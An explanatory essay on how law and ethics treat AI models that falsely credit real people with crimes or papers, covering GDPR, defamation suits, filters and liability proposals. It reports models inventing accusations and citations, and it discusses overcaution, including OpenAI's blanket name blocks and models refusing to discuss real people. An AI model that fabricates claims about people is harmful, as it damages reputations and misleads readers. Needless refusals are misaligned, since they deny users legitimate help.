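Hamburg's data-protection commissioner argued in a 2024 discussion paper that language models do not store personal data, because a model consists of numerical parameters and none of them is a record about a particular person. On this view, people have rights over what goes into a chatbot and what comes out, but not over the model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, concluded in December 2024, however, that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. It said authorities must decide case by case, partly by considering how likely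 it is that someone could extract the data.

A copyright ruling gives the Board's position some support. In a 2025 judgment published by Gesetze Bayern, Bavaria's database of court decisions, a Munich court found that a language model's parameters can contain memorised text and held the operators liable for outputs that simple prompts produced. The judgment has been appealed, and copyright law does not define personal data, but the finding makes it harder to argue that parameters can never contain anything recognisable.

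Memorisation explains true statements better than invented ones, however. Presumably no training text reported that Holmen had killed his sons or mentioned the 2019 *Nature* article credited to Ivan Oransky. A model may have learned, correctly, that Oransky writes about research misconduct and that *Nature* covers it. Removing those associations would delete accurate information to prevent one false combination.

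One practical test is whether the model repeats the same error. If it names the same nonexistent article whenever someone asks about a researcher, its parameters encode the mistake in some useful sense, however the law classifies it. If the title changes each time, as DeepSeek-V3's answers about Kalai's birthday did, there is no specific stored title to correct.

The dispute affects the remedy more than the duty to be accurate. Generating an answer about a named person uses personal data, so the accuracy rule should apply to the answer on either view. If only outputs count as personal data, a filter that reliably blocks the false statement may be enough. If the model counts too, a filter leaves the inaccurate data in place, and an authority could require the developer to change the model, as noyb wants.

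OpenAI could still argue that it has taken every reasonable step, or that its purpose is to generate probable text, not to keep records about people. The second argument is reasonable when a user asks for a short story, but much weaker when someone asks who Holmen is. noyb's lawyer Joakim Söderberg also rejects the usual disclaimer as a defence, saying a small notice about possible mistakes "clearly isn't enough".

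### What the GDPR offers someone credited with an invented paper

A researcher in Europe could send the developer the prompt and the false reference and ask for a correction, but the correction may cover only one title. Blocking "Education governance and datafication" would not prevent a model from crediting Williamson with another invented paper on the same subject. He would need the developer to stop the model from guessing about his work, which goes well beyond correcting a record. The developer also has no list of the papers its model might invent.

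Citation databases are a simpler case because they keep ordinary records. Diomidis Spinellis, who works in Athens, could ask Google to correct a specific Google Scholar entry without any dispute over what a model's parameters contain. A request to a journal is less certain to succeed. The GDPR requires countries to make exceptions for journalism and academic expression where these are necessary to protect free speech. A publisher might rely on one to leave its reference list unchanged, though it is hard to see how keeping a citation to a nonexistent paper serves academic freedom.

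The two dead professors named in the journal Spinellis investigated would have no claim under the GDPR, because it protects only the living.

### Two disputes that ended without a ruling

Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Victoria, Australia, helped expose a bribery scandal. ChatGPT described him as one of the people convicted and imprisoned for it. This appears to be the same kind of mix-up as in James Keene's case.

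In 2023 Hood's lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to correct the statement or face a possible defamation suit. He never sued, mainly because of the cost, according to 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), which cites the *Canberra Times*. By February 2024 OpenAI had changed how the newer version of ChatGPT described him, while the older version showed an error message when asked about him. Hood therefore got much of what he wanted from the letter, although the error message also withheld the true story, which reflects well on him.

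The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac had stronger evidence of harm. According to Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google*, the Sipekne'katik First Nation, a community north of Halifax, confronted him with a Google AI Overview in December 2025 and cancelled one of his concerts. The overview falsely described him as a registered sex offender convicted of sexual assault and of luring a child online. The First Nation later apologised publicly.

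MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario in February 2026 for $1.5 million. He argued that Google was liable for the "foreseeable republication" of the overview, according to the Irish Examiner's *Canadian fiddler sues Google after AI Overview wrongly claimed he was a sex offender*. He could identify people who had believed the statement and a concert he had lost because of it. Canadian law would also have helped him, since it presumes that a defamatory statement is false and does not require a public figure to prove actual malice. The case might have become the first clear test of an AI company's liability under those rules, but MacIsaac ended it with a notice filed on 29 July 2026 (105.9 The Region, 2026).

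## What AI developers owe to people falsely named

German courts ordered Google and xAI to stop repeating particular statements but did not say how the companies should have designed or tested their software.

Legal liability is only part of what a developer might owe. Charles Hodges and Stephanie Moore have almost no legal claim over the paper they never wrote, but they could still fairly complain to the developer of a model that invented it. The case for a duty to people like them has four premises:

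1. Developers can foresee that their models will credit some real people with things they did not write, say or do.
2. Those people did not agree to the risk and cannot watch for the errors.
3. Developers can make the errors rarer at a cost they can bear.
4. Anyone who can foresee harm to people unable to protect themselves, and can reduce it at a bearable cost, should do so.

If all four premises are true, developers should work to prevent false attributions and correct the ones people report. This is a moral argument, and it could be sound even where no court would enforce its conclusion. Few people would reject the fourth premise, which is a general principle, so most objections concern the facts.

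### What developers can foresee

Before releasing a model, companies have testers try to make it produce harmful answers, a practice called red teaming. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) describes tests that look for false stories about individuals, which can come with made-up quotations and newspaper articles. In one such story, GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, falsely wrote that Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. He has written academic articles on trade secrets, which may explain the association.

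A developer can foresee this kind of error without foreseeing who will suffer from it. That distinction protected OpenAI in *Walters*, because actual malice concerns a particular statement, but it matters much less morally. A ladder manufacturer that knows some of its rungs will break can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know who would be standing on them.

Volokh points out in Reason's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* that OpenAI's 100-page technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, discusses self-harm advice, hateful content and help with planning violence, but never mentions libel, defamation or reputation. OpenAI may have overlooked the risk, but that would be a poor excuse. A California court has held that a manufacturer's failure to consider a risk can be evidence of a design defect.

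A developer has a better excuse when the user provoked the falsehood. Someone who asks for a story in which a senator robs a bank knows the robbery is fiction. Volokh argues in The Volokh Conspiracy that people who deliberately evade a chatbot's safeguards will probably know the results are unreliable, so they are less likely to think worse of the person named.

A sincere question can also lead a model to invent an accusation. Volokh asked GPT-4 for ten real examples of American law professors convicted of crimes. It gave two. One was a real professor who, according to the model, had been accused of plagiarism but not convicted. When Volokh asked for details, the model withdrew the allegation. His question assumed that there were ten such professors, but any curious person might have asked it, so developers should expect questions like it.

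### What users and warnings can change

Many published false attributions passed through someone who could have stopped them. Steven Schwartz could have told the court that he could not find *Varghese*, and Deloitte's staff could have looked up Lisa Burton Crawford's books. In *Inevitable Errors*, Lidsky and Daves (2025) would treat a user who carelessly spreads an invented accusation like an incompetent or unscrupulous journalist who relies on a bad source.

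The user's carelessness reduces the developer's blame most when the user signs the finished work, as the author of a paper does. In an article from the law firm Thompson Coburn (2026), a libel lawyer describes finding an invented quotation under his name in what he takes to be AI-generated clickbait. The quotation fitted the clickbait's theme that publishers must laboriously verify every assertion. That is wrong about suits by public figures, so a reader who thought the quotation was real might have doubted that the lawyer knew his own field. Whoever published the clickbait without checking it seems more to blame than the developer.

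When a customer reads a false answer about Wolf River Electric and cancels a contract, no author or editor has checked the answer first. The person named may also have nobody to sue. Henderson and colleagues point out that a user who passes on a falsehood in good faith may escape liability because they didn't know it was false, and that the developer may escape for the same reason.

Developers also warn users about errors. Volokh replies that users who accept a warning may give up their own right to sue, but not that of the person falsely named. US defamation law has long allowed suits against people who repeat an accusation while saying they don't believe it. Labeling the text as fiction is different, because it withdraws the factual claim. Developers don't describe their chatbots as fiction writers, since they want people to rely on them.

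Warnings still have some value. Lambert explains that in *Walters*, OpenAI's warnings and its "great lengths to reduce hallucination" helped defeat the claim of actual malice. A warning can also lead a careful reader to check. But this mostly benefits that reader, and the person named depends on every other reader being as careful.

In Reason's *The First Stab Theory*, Volokh considers what he thinks may be the best argument for protecting developers from libel suits. On this argument, a chatbot's answer can help someone start their research, much as a neighbour's report of suspected child abuse can help the police start an investigation. The law protects people who make such reports, even mistaken ones, because the police will investigate before they act.

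Volokh objects that users often stop at the first answer, especially when a mistake would do them little harm. His example is a doctor whom an AI system falsely describes as guilty of malpractice. A prospective patient has no reason to investigate because they can choose another doctor, but enough such decisions could ruin the doctor's practice. The legal process also has protections that a chat lacks, including penalties for lying and a hearing at which the accused can reply. Volokh expects more people to stop at the first answer as models become more reliable, so greater accuracy could make each remaining error more harmful.

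### What prevention costs

Negligence law has a rough test for whether a company should take a precaution, which the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947:

B < P × L

B is the burden, or cost, of the precaution, P is how much it lowers the chance of harm, and L is the size of the harm. Suppose that checking answers about real people costs a tenth of a cent per answer and prevents one false accusation in every 100,000 answers. If a false accusation does $1,000 of harm on average, P × L is one cent, ten times the cost of the check. If the errors are instead invented but respectable citations that do $50 of harm each, P × L is a twentieth of a cent, and the check is not worth its cost.

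These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones, but they show why the argument for precautions is stronger for accusations than for flattering references. L also includes harm to people who are not the developer's customers, so a developer that considers only what its users will pay for leaves that harm out.

Web search and automatic reference checks already prevent many errors. Volokh suggests that a system could also confirm that a quotation exists before displaying it, or omit the quotation marks when it cannot. Readers would then have less reason to think the words are genuine, but the answer could still attribute to someone an opinion they never held. He also suggests rechecking any answer that seems to accuse someone of misconduct. GPT-4 withdrew the plagiarism allegation when Volokh asked a second question, and software could submit that question automatically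 before the user sees the first answer.

Too much caution can also do harm. Volokh warns in Reason's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* that developers who fear lawsuits may restrict any output that names real people. A reporter can take extra care with a story about a private person, but a model cannot reliably tell private people from public officials, so its developer might make it more guarded about both. Henderson and colleagues fear systems that only praise people or refuse to discuss them, which could hide true information about a sexual predator. Small companies would also find it harder than large ones to pay for lawsuits and insurance.

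Developers can therefore bear the cost of many precautions, but not of promising to eliminate every error. A reasonable duty would still allow some false attributions. Lidsky and Daves go further and argue that hallucinations are inevitable and sometimes desirable, so defamation law should leave "breathing space" for them, as it does for some human mistakes.

### Three ways to correct a reported error

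Suppose Ivan Oransky tells a developer that its chatbot credits him with a 2019 *Nature* article he did not write. The developer could filter the chatbot's output, give the model correct information when someone asks about him, or retrain the model.

Volokh describes how a filter might work. The model writes its answer, and a separate program compares it with a table of statements the developer knows to be false. If the answer contains one of these statements, the program removes the statement before the user sees the answer. The developer writes the program once and adds a row to the table after each valid complaint, without changing the model.

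A simple filter that searches for Oransky's name near the title would miss a version of the title with one word changed. It would also block an accurate answer explaining that the article does not exist. Volokh accepts that any such filter will stop some true statements and miss some false ones, and asks only that companies take reasonable steps. He finds it hard to believe that a company whose model scores near the 90th percentile on the bar exam cannot check whether an answer links a particular name to an embezzlement conviction. Models have improved greatly since he wrote that in 2023, so companies have even less excuse now.

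With retrieval, the developer stores a correct record about a person, which for Oransky might list his real publications, and adds it to the model's input whenever a question concerns that person. This can prevent errors that nobody has reported yet, because the model has accurate information to use, but only if the software finds the right record and the model follows it. Even text copied exactly from a source can mislead. Henderson and colleagues describe a Google search about what to do when someone has a seizure. Google presented a list from a real web page as advice, but the page had listed those actions as things not to do.

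Retraining adjusts the model's parameters using examples in which it gives the correct answer or declines. The correction can carry over to questions worded differently, but its effects are harder to confine than a filter's, and testers can try only some of the possible questions. An error may also disappear without a deliberate correction. GPT-4 did not repeat GPT-3.5's accusation against Lemley, perhaps because it was better at declining such questions in general.

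A filter is the quickest remedy for a single reported falsehood. Retrieval helps more when a model keeps attributing new fabricated work to the same person. In Europe, developers may also have a legal reason to retrain the model, because authorities have not settled whether a filter satisfies the right to correction.

### The names ChatGPT would not write

OpenAI used a much cruder filter, which became publicly known around the start of December 2024, when users found that ChatGPT stopped with an error instead of writing "David Mayer". Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* lists five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

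In tests reported in 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer*, typing a blocked name anywhere in a prompt ended the reply, even mid-conversation. TechSpot reports that users could not get around the block by typing a name backwards and asking ChatGPT to reverse it. However, Willison (2024) notes that the names worked normally in OpenAI's API, which other companies use to access its models. OpenAI had therefore blocked the names in the ChatGPT apps, not in the model, so the block did not prevent false statements in other companies' products.

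Some of the names belong to people who had complained. Hood, the Australian mayor, had threatened to sue, and a Techdirt reader noticed the block on his name about a month later. Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, had written that ChatGPT defamed him. The reason for the block on "David Mayer" is less clear. The forum thread *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer* links the name to the environmentalist David Mayer de Rothschild and to a historian, and mentions a theory that somebody had made a request under European privacy law. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and ChatGPT soon began writing it again. The other five names stayed blocked for the time being.

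A name block stops every false statement that uses the name, but it also stops true ones and affects everyone else with the same name, even if they have no connection with the complaint. A teacher with a pupil called David Faber could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list, and a job applicant called Brian Hood could not have used it to improve a CV that included his name.

A more precise filter can block fewer good answers. Suppose that 1,000 answers mention someone called David Faber and ten of them repeat a false claim about one particular man. Blocking the name removes the ten false answers and 990 good ones. A filter aimed at the claim might miss two of the false answers and wrongly stop 20 good ones, which is slightly worse for the man who complained but much better for his namesakes. If the accusation is serious, a developer might reasonably block the name for a few days while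 it builds the better filter. Leaving the block in place for more than a year, as OpenAI did with Hood's name, is much harder to justify.

### Models that anyone can download

After releasing an open-weight model, a developer can remove the download page or publish a corrected version, but it can't change the copies people have already downloaded. A filter or a store of correct records helps only if whoever runs a copy installs it.

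When Senator Marsha Blackburn complained about the allegation that Gemma had invented, Google removed the model from AI Studio, a website where people could try it. According to AI CERTs, critics called the removal cosmetic because the model's parameters were still circulating online. The removal kept Gemma from making another accusation to casual visitors on Google's site, but copies elsewhere could still produce one.

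Developers of open-weight models therefore have more reason to prevent errors before release. They could also publish known falsehoods and corrections in a form that other operators can install. After a complaint, responsibility would fall mainly on the company that runs the copy and can still change its output.

### A duty to act on notice

In *Large Libel Models? Liability for AI Output* (2023), Volokh argues that existing defamation law supports a duty to act once somebody reports a specific false statement and a duty to design the system with reasonable care.

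He compares a developer that has received notice to a newspaper. In a 1989 case, a newspaper had access to recordings that might have cleared the man it was about to accuse, but nobody there listened to them. The Supreme Court held that deliberately avoiding the truth in this way could show actual malice. Bookshops can also become liable once they know that a particular book they sell is defamatory.

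Volokh would limit the work this involves. Developers would not have to investigate who is right when a credible newspaper reports an accusation and the person named disputes it. But a quick search is enough to show that an article does not contain a quotation a chatbot attributed to it.

Once a public figure has complained, the developer must try to block the reported claim and close variations of it. This duty suits public figures because the complaint gives the developer the knowledge that US law requires. Starbuck's case against Google shows that the parties may still disagree about what a notice covered.

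Correcting errors only after someone reports them does nothing for a researcher who never saw the output. Someone who shares a name with a criminal can report the error, but a simple table of false statements will not solve the problem, because the developer needs to know which facts belong to which person. "Jeffrey Battle was convicted" is true of one man, and a careless filter would hide his conviction to protect Jeffery Battle.

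Henderson and colleagues warn that people could misuse the system to remove true statements, as some have done with copyright complaints. They also worry that rules that base liability on what a company knew will reward ignorance, because a company that studies and corrects its model's errors creates evidence that it knew about them, while one that never looks may be safer in court. They argue that a company should not become liable because it tried in good faith to remove false statements.

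### A duty of careful design

Developers have a duty to design their models carefully even before anyone complains. Volokh borrows the test for this duty from product liability, where the injured person typically has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. Someone misquoted by a chatbot might argue that the developer should have checked quotations against their sources.

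Henderson and colleagues propose instead that a developer be liable only if it had not used standard practices for reducing false statements, regardless of what anyone at the company knew. A company that followed an agreed list of these practices would have a "safe harbour" from liability. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, also favour objective standards. They reason that AI programs do not have intentions as people do, so a law that requires intention might make the use of these programs immune from liability.

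The safe harbour would tell small companies in advance what they must do, but its list of requirements could quickly go out of date, or be too weak if the whole industry does too little. Judge Hand considered that problem in a 1932 case about two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. Most tugs did not carry radios that could receive weather warnings, but he held that common practice does not settle what is reasonable, because an entire industry may be slow to adopt a useful device.

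Of the three standards, careful design does the most for the researcher who never saw the output, because it can prevent the error without her having to discover anything. If it fails, she still can't sue over an error she doesn't know about. John Goldberg, reviewing Volokh's article in Jotwell, describes someone in a slightly better position, who hears from a friend that a chatbot defames him but can't find out who else has seen the statement. Goldberg expects him to struggle to prove that it caused him any loss. An early draft of new guidance for US courts would award only a token sum to many claimants who can't prove harm to their reputation.

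Lidsky and Daves would require developers to provide warnings and to keep search records for a limited time so that claimants can show who read a statement. They would treat developers that did both as distributors, like bookshops. The records would be valuable evidence, but they would also contain other people's private questions, so a court would need to allow access only to the answers that concern the claimant.

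If AI output is protected speech, which Volokh (2024) considers likely in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, the Constitution prevents a public figure such as Starbuck from winning damages by showing careless design alone. Henderson and colleagues reply that the actual-malice rule exists to protect vigorous public debate and seems less relevant to software, which has no state of mind. Unless courts accept their argument, public figures have a moral claim to careful design but no right to damages for carelessness alone.

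Careful design matters even more to people who share a name, because the mistake often happens when software combines facts about two people. A system could ask the user which Jeffrey Battle they mean, or describe each man separately. It could also attach a conviction to someone only if a second detail, such as a birthplace or employer, matches the source.

### Liability without fault

Under strict liability, a developer would pay for harm from a false statement even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Defamation law in English-speaking countries worked roughly this way for centuries, and US courts moved away from it only after *Sullivan*.

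*Just Strict Liability*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, defends strict liability as fair. It argues that people can notice when an action is about to hurt someone and change course, but machines lack this social understanding. A company that replaces human judgement with a machine therefore takes less care than it owes others, even if the machine rarely makes mistakes. One of the article's examples is automated journalism. It would apply strict liability when software replaces a person, but only negligence when software helps someone who stays in control. By that reasoning, an AI Overview might fall under strict liability, while a tool that suggests references to an author who then checks them might not.

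Strict liability also has practical advantages. A claimant would not need to understand how a developer trains its models, and a developer that had to pay for every harmful error would have a financial reason to look for better precautions.

Henderson and colleagues reject the idea because they think it could shut down a promising industry. That prediction is hard to assess without knowing how many claimants could prove harm, and Goldberg thinks it is more reasonable to fear too little liability than too much. A clearer risk is silence, since a developer that must pay for every mistake about people called David Mayer could save money by stopping its models from mentioning them.

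The US Constitution rules out strict liability in suits by public figures and in suits by private people over matters of public interest. Strict liability might be possible for purely private matters, but Volokh notes that almost all states require negligence there too.

The table compares how the three standards would affect three people.

| Person falsely named | Duty to act on notice | Duty of careful design | Liability without fault |
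|---|---|---|---|
| Public figure who has complained | Developer must try to stop the reported claim | Fewer errors, but no US damages for carelessness alone | Ruled out by the actual-malice requirement in the US |
| Researcher who never saw the output | No protection until someone reports it | Fewer errors, but little chance of compensation | A right to payment that the researcher does not know about |
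| Person sharing a name with someone else | Useful if the correction separates the two people | Software can separate them before it answers | Possible payment, but also a reason to avoid the name |

Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, expect the best liability rules for AI to vary by type of case. For false attribution, a duty to design carefully and a duty to act when notified of an error seem to work best together. The first protects people who do not know about an error, and the second deals with the errors that remain. Strict liability seems most reasonable when a private person can prove that they lost a job or contract because of a false accusation, though in the United States it would often conflict with the Constitution.

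If the three standards cover only harm to reputation, none of them gives Hodges and Moore much of a legal claim. In Reason's *Other Torts (Besides Libel) and Liability for AI Companies*, Volokh would generally apply the same rules to false-light claims, but false light does not fit their case either. The moral argument still applies to them, because a developer that can easily check a reference against a database has a reason to do so even when an error would injure nobody's reputation.

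### Duties already in force

No general statute in the United States specifies how developers must prevent false statements about people or how quickly they must correct them. Their duties come from defamation law, which gives them a strong reason to act when notified of a false statement and exposes them to negligence claims by private individuals. Courts have not yet decided what careful design requires. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* predicts that future claimants will argue that false information is a product defect.

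European regulators have asked for more. In April 2023, after temporarily blocking ChatGPT, Italy's data-protection authority told OpenAI to let people correct false information about themselves in ChatGPT's output, whether or not they used the service. If correction was technically impossible, OpenAI had to let them request erasure. A task force of European data-protection authorities said in May 2024 that warning users about errors is not enough to satisfy the GDPR's accuracy rule.

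The EU is also about to extend strict liability to software. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products, including AI systems, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. But people can claim compensation under it only for physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, so it doesn't cover a false accusation that only damages someone's reputation.

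### What developers promise

In its late 2024 privacy policy, OpenAI invited people to report false statements about themselves in ChatGPT's output. It warned that it might be unable to correct every error, but said people could then ask it to remove their personal information from the output. This is a real commitment to people who have never used ChatGPT, but when OpenAI can't correct an error, they may have to choose between a false description and no description.

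In its terms of use from the same period, OpenAI told users to check output for accuracy and prohibited them from relying on output about a person for decisions that could significantly affect that person, such as hiring or lending. The prohibition would prevent some of the worst harm if users obeyed it. But it puts the duty on users, and a rejected job applicant will seldom know that an employer broke it.

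Developers also publish guidelines for how their models should behave. In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI ranked a confident wrong answer below no answer, while most benchmarks create the opposite incentive. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic likewise asks the model not to express more confidence than it has. A model that followed either document would not guess the title of a researcher's paper. But these guidelines are goals for training, and the person named cannot enforce them.

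### Proposals in Congress

US senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley have proposed going much further. Their AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court when these systems cause harm, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. Hawley compared an AI system to a defective toy car that injures a child.

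Congress Docket's *A bill to establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products* lists four grounds for a claim against a developer: negligent design, negligent instructions or warnings, breach of an express promise about the product, and an unreasonably dangerous defect. The last would not require proof of fault. An injured person claiming negligent design would usually have to show that a safer design was feasible, as in Volokh's proposal.

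The senators seem to have been thinking mainly of physical and psychological injuries, but their definition of harm includes damage to reputation, according to PolicyRisk. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* explains that a broader 2026 Senate proposal also covers reputational injury. Under rules like these, a company in Wolf River Electric's position might be able to sue without proving what Google's employees knew. Starbuck would probably still have to prove actual malice, because Congress cannot remove a constitutional requirement by statute.

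Goldberg predicted that Congress might instead protect AI companies, as it protected internet companies with Section 230 in 1996. So far it has done neither. The AI LEAD Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law before then.
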